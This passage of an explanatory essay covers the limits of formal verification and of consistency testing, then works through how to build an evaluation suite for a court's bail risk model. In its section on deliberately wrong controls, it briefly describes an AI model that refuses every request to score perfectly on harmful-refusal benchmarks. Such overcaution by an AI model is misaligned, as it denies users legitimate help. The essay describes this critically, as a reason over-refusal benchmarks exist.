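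This is far stronger than any number of successful fuzz tests, and Claude found and fixed bugs that fuzzing had missed. But "doesn't crash" is a limited specification, like "is in order". An image-decoding library could return a blank image for every file and still satisfy it, unless an assertion checked the image. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a proof with a more demanding specification, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, conforms to its published standard.

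Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The proof can't show that the description is accurate, so Anthropic tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. According to OpenNET, the results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences, which would be about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

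Proofs also depend on software that they don't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an account of testing another version of zlib, which has proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In 105 million runs, the tester found no memory errors in the verified code. The test did find two bugs, both in code that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

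### Checking what a theorem states

Mathematicians use Lean to check theorems as well as programs. A proof that Lean accepts proves the formal statement, the version of the theorem written in code. People still have to check that this statement expresses the theorem they intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement.

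A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the code accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be true regardless of any facts about powers, and Lean would accept a very short proof, which would be a trivial solution like the empty list.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such mistakes by reading the statement, but the statement may depend on a long chain of definitions. The AI company Axiom recently used its system to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. According to Xena, the proof itself is by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition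 would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false, in which case no proof could exist. The proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make the theorem false, but weaker evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

Comparing the statement with one that experts have already checked is more reliable. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days. Nobody has to read all of it to trust the result, because Lean checked the steps and a comparison program confirmed that the final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

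Claude's proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean accepts axioms without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in its review of another verification project, so someone could otherwise declare the hard part of a theorem as an axiom and prove only the rest. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people with a new proof, also covers the basic questions of whether the code compiles and whether Lean is checking the proof at all. Even compiling a proof of this size is difficult. Xena describes running out of memory on an ordinary machine and needing one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

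A formal statement can also be right but cover less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers by an AI model, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, which doesn't establish the conjecture.

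In December, OpenAI posted six papers by its model on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. A single counterexample would disprove the conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted a proof of one. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which is a separate theorem from the one Lean checked.

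## Designing an evaluation suite that catches consistent errors

A proof checker can't determine whether a specification expresses what people wanted, and a test suite has the same weakness. Someone first has to decide what the tests should show. Suppose a court is deciding whether to rely on a model that uses a defendant's record to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date if released. The model recommends release when its estimate is below 10%.

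Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this difficulty, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that it arises well beyond criminal justice, wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

The records can also mislead. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. When a judge denied bail, the defendant failed to appear in only 0.01% of cases, because those defendants were in custody. A model trained on the raw records can therefore learn that defendants like those denied bail are the most likely to appear in court if released.

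### What the suite should show

"The model makes good bail decisions" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that if the court releases everyone the model recommends for release, at most 10% will miss a court date. That claim covers some defendants whom judges now detain, so the suite needs evidence about them. The claim leaves out the risk of new crimes, which judges also consider, so a good result wouldn't show that the releases are safe.

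In measurement theory, a measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies this distinction to AI benchmarks, which can give the same score each time while covering too little of what they are meant to test.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found the same gap in language models that judge which of two responses is better. They tested 21 such judges across about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly favored whichever response was in one position. An unbiased judge that sees every pair in both orders picks each position half the time, but Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time.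 Swapping the order revealed this bias, which repeating the same comparison would not have done. However, a judge that preferred confident wrong answers regardless of position would pass both tests.

Many benchmarks don't establish what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured that ability, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Coverage is uneven too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight or self-replication.

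An evaluator can check a benchmark's validity by seeing which other benchmarks rank models similarly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that share a label, such as "bias", often ranked models quite differently. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, correlated more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks.

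One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that safety benchmarks may correlate weakly because the concepts they measure have several parts, not because the tests are faulty. The bail suite should therefore check that a high score doesn't merely reflect skill at reading court files.

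### Controls that ought to fail

Before testing the real model, the evaluator can build several models that are wrong by design and run them through the suite, much as mutation testing plants faults in a program. If one of them passes, the real model could be wrong in the same way and pass too.

The suite might start with two rules. Rewording a file or reordering the charges shouldn't change the predicted risk that a defendant will miss court, and adding a missed court date to the defendant's history shouldn't lower it. The second rule has to fit what the model predicts. Fluri and colleagues tested whether a worse criminal record ever improved a suspect's chances of bail, which is a fair rule for bail decisions as a whole. But a more serious charge doesn't necessarily make someone more likely to miss court, so breaking that rule wouldn't prove an error in this model.

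All five controls in the table can pass both starting rules.

| Control | What it does | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Gives everyone a 5% risk | A stricter ordering rule |
| Offence counter | Looks only at the number of past offences | A stricter ordering rule |
| Shrunken risk | Divides another model's risk estimates by ten | Outcomes of released defendants |
| Detention as failure | Learns from records altered to show that every detained defendant missed court | Outcomes of defendants whom only some judges would release |
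| Detention as appearance | Learns from the unaltered records, in which detained defendants came to court | Outcomes of defendants whom only some judges would release |

The stricter rule requires a model to assign a higher risk to a defendant who has missed five court dates than to an otherwise identical defendant who has missed none. The constant model fails because its output is always the same, and the offence counter fails because it doesn't take missed court dates into account.

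Some safety benchmarks already exclude a trivial solution like this. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of refusing harmful ones, so researchers introduced *over-refusal* benchmarks, which penalize refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models scoring higher on one type of benchmark tended to score lower on the other, so reporting only one score could hide a bad tradeoff.

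Consistency rules can't exclude the shrunken-risk control, which divides every defendant's risk of failing to appear by ten. The control keeps defendants in the same order and still treats reworded files alike. If it also raises each defendant's probability of appearing by the amount the risk fell, the two still add up to 100%. But it recommends release for anyone whose original risk was below 100%, which is almost everyone.

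The last two controls come from Steging and Zbiegień, who compared ways of filling in the missing outcomes. One assumes that everyone in detention would have missed court, and the other that everyone would have appeared. A developer can force both models to obey the ordering rules during training. Because the models make opposite assumptions about detained defendants, a suite that both pass hasn't tested the part of the claim that concerns those defendants. Steging and Zbiegień suggest the two assumptions could serve as upper and lower bounds.

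### Anchors where the candidates disagree

The most obvious anchors are defendants whom judges released, because the court knows whether they returned. These anchors reveal the errors in the shrunken-risk control. If it gives a group of defendants a 1% risk of missing court and 10% of them miss it, its estimates are far too low.

Cases of released defendants are much less useful for telling the last two controls apart. Steging and Zbiegień combined five ways of handling missing outcomes with three types of model and scored the results on cases with known outcomes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, all 15 combinations scored between 9.8 and 11.5. Yet changing how missing outcomes were handled altered the predictions more than changing the type of model did. Adding thousands more such anchors would mostly test points on which the candidates already agree.

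The evaluator should run all the candidates that pass the consistency tests on the same cases, find where their recommendations differ, and look for outcomes in those cases. For bail, many of these cases will be defendants whom some judges release and others detain. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges will release some defendants of the kind that stricter judges detain, and the evaluator can see how those defendants behave after release.

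This method can't cover every defendant. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants may be ineligible for bail under any judge. Standard statistical corrections give more weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones, but these corrections assume that every defendant had some chance of release.

Even so, an evaluator can sometimes settle a comparison without the missing outcomes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that a system's recommendations are easy to check where the system is stricter than the human, because the human's decision revealed the outcome, but impossible to check directly where the system is more lenient.

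*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used this asymmetry in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. The judge decided 943 cases without it. The score would have been stricter in 195 of these, recommending cash bail where the judge required no deposit, and more lenient in 89.

Suppose that 39 of the 195 defendants missed court. The score was then right about those 39 and the judge was right about the other 156, so the score made 117 more errors. That gap shrinks to 28 if the score was right about all 89 defendants on whom it was more lenient, and grows to 206 if it was wrong about all of them. The score does worse than the judge either way and, apart from sampling error, would do so whenever fewer than about 27% of the 195 missed court.

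In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range further by combining the cases with and without the score. They found that following the score alone would have misclassified significantly more defendants than the judge did, both for missing court and for new violent crime. Showing the judge the score didn't significantly improve accuracy, and replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results.

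The court's claim is harder to settle. Suppose the model recommends release for 1,000 past defendants. Judges released 800 of them, of whom 80 missed court, and detained the other 200. The observed rate of 10% fits the claim but leaves out the detained defendants. The rate for all 1,000 would be 8% if every detained defendant would have appeared, and 28% if none would have. The claim holds only if at most 20 of the 200 would have missed court, which would make them no riskier than the defendants judges released.

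### Developers who know the test

Once a court publishes its suite, vendors have a reason to train for it. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter in practice. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing by improving on any others.

If the evaluator draws the tests at random from a private pool, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across everything the pool might contain. That can include tasks the evaluator hasn't thought of, as long as the developer believes they could come up. But a developer who correctly guesses that the pool has no cases from rural counties has no reason to prepare for them.

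Each round of testing also reveals part of the pool. Let N be the number of tasks that matter, k the number tested per round and t the number of rounds. Let B be the largest possible gap between two models' scores on one task. Under simplifying assumptions, Truong and colleagues prove that the loss from the developer's specialization is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

No loss can exceed B, so this guarantee adds nothing once kt reaches a third of N. With 1,000 tasks, that happens after 17 rounds of 20 tasks or 67 rounds of five. Smaller rounds leak less but give noisier scores, and going from 20 tasks to five doubles the standard error. Truong and colleagues tested these tradeoffs in a simulation based on exam questions, not with real developers.

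Renewing the pool of test items counteracts the leakage if the new items fill gaps. More questions of the same kind don't help much, because the vendor has already learned what the evaluator tends to ask. Truong and colleagues suggest finding gaps through incident reports and regular audits of coverage. A court could review every case in which a defendant missed a hearing after a release recommendation, then add test items for any pattern the suite didn't cover. Progress may be slow, since HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

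Secrecy protects anchors better than it protects consistency rules. A vendor who doesn't know the hidden outcomes has to predict them, which requires some skill at the task. But the vendor can train for consistency in general, and a consistently wrong model passes even rules the vendor has never seen. The hidden part of the suite therefore needs anchors as well as rules.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests make public scrutiny harder, which matters a great deal when a model influences whether someone goes to jail. A court could publish the rules and scoring method from the start, keep only the cases private, and release each batch of cases after retiring it, as far as the defendants' privacy allows.

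### Searching for failures and acting on them

Random testing can miss the worst violations, as it did with chess engines, so the evaluator should also search for them. Fluri and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only in close cases, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily changed half of its "no violation" predictions.

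For the bail model, the evaluator could find which parts of a record most affect the predicted risk and focus the rewording on them. This is much easier with access to the model's internals, which the court can demand before buying. The test requires only modest computing for a small model. Running the original record and ten altered versions takes eleven runs per defendant, or about 17,000 runs for a group the size of Fluri and colleagues' 1,560 suspects.

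A violation doesn't prove that the model is worse than the judges it would assist, just as Leela's violations don't make it weaker than human chess players. A workable policy therefore applies the veto at two levels. If the model breaks a rule on a defendant's record, the judge gets no recommendation in that case. If violations exceed a rate the court set in advance, or cluster in one group of defendants, the court stops using the model until the vendor has explained and fixed the cause.

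After a fix, the evaluator needs fresh checks, because the vendor may have repaired only the cases that failed. If the model passes them, it can move on to the next stage of evaluation, but the court shouldn't treat the pass as approval.

### Counting the errors that pass

Many organizations send outputs that fail a consistency test to human reviewers and accept the rest, so the reviewers never see the consistent errors. To estimate how many there are, someone has to label a random sample of the outputs that passed.

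If a share p of the items that passed is wrong, a random sample of n of them contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In the financial questions that Zhang studied, 5.8% of the answers that passed were wrong. The table shows how likely a sample is to miss every error, and how high the error rate could still be if the sample contains none.

| Labels | Chance of finding no errors if 5.8% are wrong | 95% upper bound after finding none |
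|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17% | 9.5% |
| 100 | about 1 in 400 | 3.0% |
| 300 | about 1 in 60 million | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

A hundred labels are enough to discover a problem of the size Zhang found, though not to measure it precisely. Six errors in a hundred would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. If n labels reveal no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that errors are ten times rarer takes ten times as many labels. The sampled items must also be separate cases, because 300 rewordings of 30 court files provide little more evidence than the 30 files.

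These calculations assume that the labels are right. If another language model supplies the labels and repeats half of the tested model's errors, a true error rate of 5.8% is measured as 2.9%. If it repeats all of them, the measured rate is zero. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

A labelling model that does well on one benchmark may do poorly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences and twentieth on one that tests objective correctness. Raw agreement percentages can also make a judge look better than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 85% of the preference items but scored only 0.51 on the chance-corrected scale, where 1 is perfect. Part of that gap probably comes from items that people rated as ties, which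 the 85% leaves out and the corrected score apparently includes.

The estimate also becomes outdated as cases change. A state that abolishes cash bail will release different people. A court that follows the model's recommendations also changes which outcomes it can observe. If it retrains the model on the assumption that detained defendants would have missed court, the model's past recommendations to detain will be treated as evidence that they were right. The court should keep labelling a random sample of new cases and report the results by period.

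### What to publish

Zhang recommends labelling a small sample before using a consistency filter in a new field, and publishing three figures with the results. The first is the *certified-set error rate*, the share of passed items that are wrong. The second is the share of all errors that are consistent, and the third is the share of consistent errors in which the wrong answer is the same in every variant. Zhang would report the three figures separately for each kind of change to the question.

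Measuring the error rate among passed items requires labels only for those items, but measuring the share of all errors that pass the checks also requires labels for some failed items. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items pass. The evaluator labels 300 of them and finds 15 errors (5%), then labels 50 of the failed items and finds 20 errors (40%). That suggests 45 errors among all the passed items and 40 among the failed ones, so about 53% of the errors are consistent. The 5% is useful for deciding whether to trust a passed answer, and the 53% for deciding whether the checks catch enough errors.

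The third figure is less useful for bail. The only recommendations are release and detain, so a model that is wrong about a case every time must give the same wrong answer every time. For numerical answers, the evaluator must decide when two answers count as the same. In Zhang's data, the figure was 100% when the researchers shuffled the answer options and 0% when they inserted distracting text, which may reflect the question format more than the model's behavior.

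A bail suite should also report the share of release recommendations that nobody can check because the judge detained the defendant. In the earlier example, this share was 200 of 1,000 and accounted for the entire range from 8% to 28%. The court should also publish which controls passed, since each one is a known way for the model to be wrong and still pass the suite.

### When no anchors are available

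The procedure depends on anchors, which are cases with known answers. People turn to consistency tests because they lack the right answers, but evaluators can often get more anchors than they start with. When they can't get the anchors a claim needs, they should say that the suite doesn't support that claim.

Some answers can be checked only after a wait, such as whether a released defendant appears in court months later or whether a forecast about next year comes true. A court can run the model alongside its judges without showing them its recommendations, record each recommendation before the outcome is known, and score it later. This method leaves out detained defendants and forecasts too distant to wait for.

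Answers to easier cases are available sooner, but good performance on them may not carry over to harder ones, as with the human simulator in the diamond thought experiment. For bail, the easy cases are defendants whom every judge would release, and the claim is in doubt for the others. Testing at several levels of difficulty at least shows whether accuracy falls as cases get harder.

Expert panels can label cases that have no recorded outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts' decisions agree, if there is reason to think that the agreement comes from expertise. This also infers correctness from consistency, but among people rather than models. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes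 in predicting misconduct. A panel of such judges could agree and still be wrong. The evaluator should therefore first test the panel on released defendants, with the outcomes hidden, and have its members answer separately before they discuss a case.

The evaluator knows the answers to planted cases because it created them. To test the vendor's training method, the evaluator can create artificial defendants with known risks, simulate judges who detain some of them, and hide the outcomes of those detained. The vendor trains a model on the remaining data, and the evaluator compares its estimates with the true risks for everyone, including the detained. A method that fails this simple test shouldn't be used in a real court. Success is weaker evidence, because the simulated judges may differ from real ones in important ways, such as ignoring information that real judges see but that never reaches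 the file.

Even together, these sources may provide no evidence about some defendants. The court can then narrow the claim to the kinds of defendants for whom it has outcomes, and have the model make no recommendation for the rest. The narrower claim is less useful because much of a bail model's possible benefit comes from identifying people whom judges detain unnecessarily. Nobody can learn about those people unless some court releases a few of them, and judges and legislators, not the evaluator, should decide whether to take that risk.
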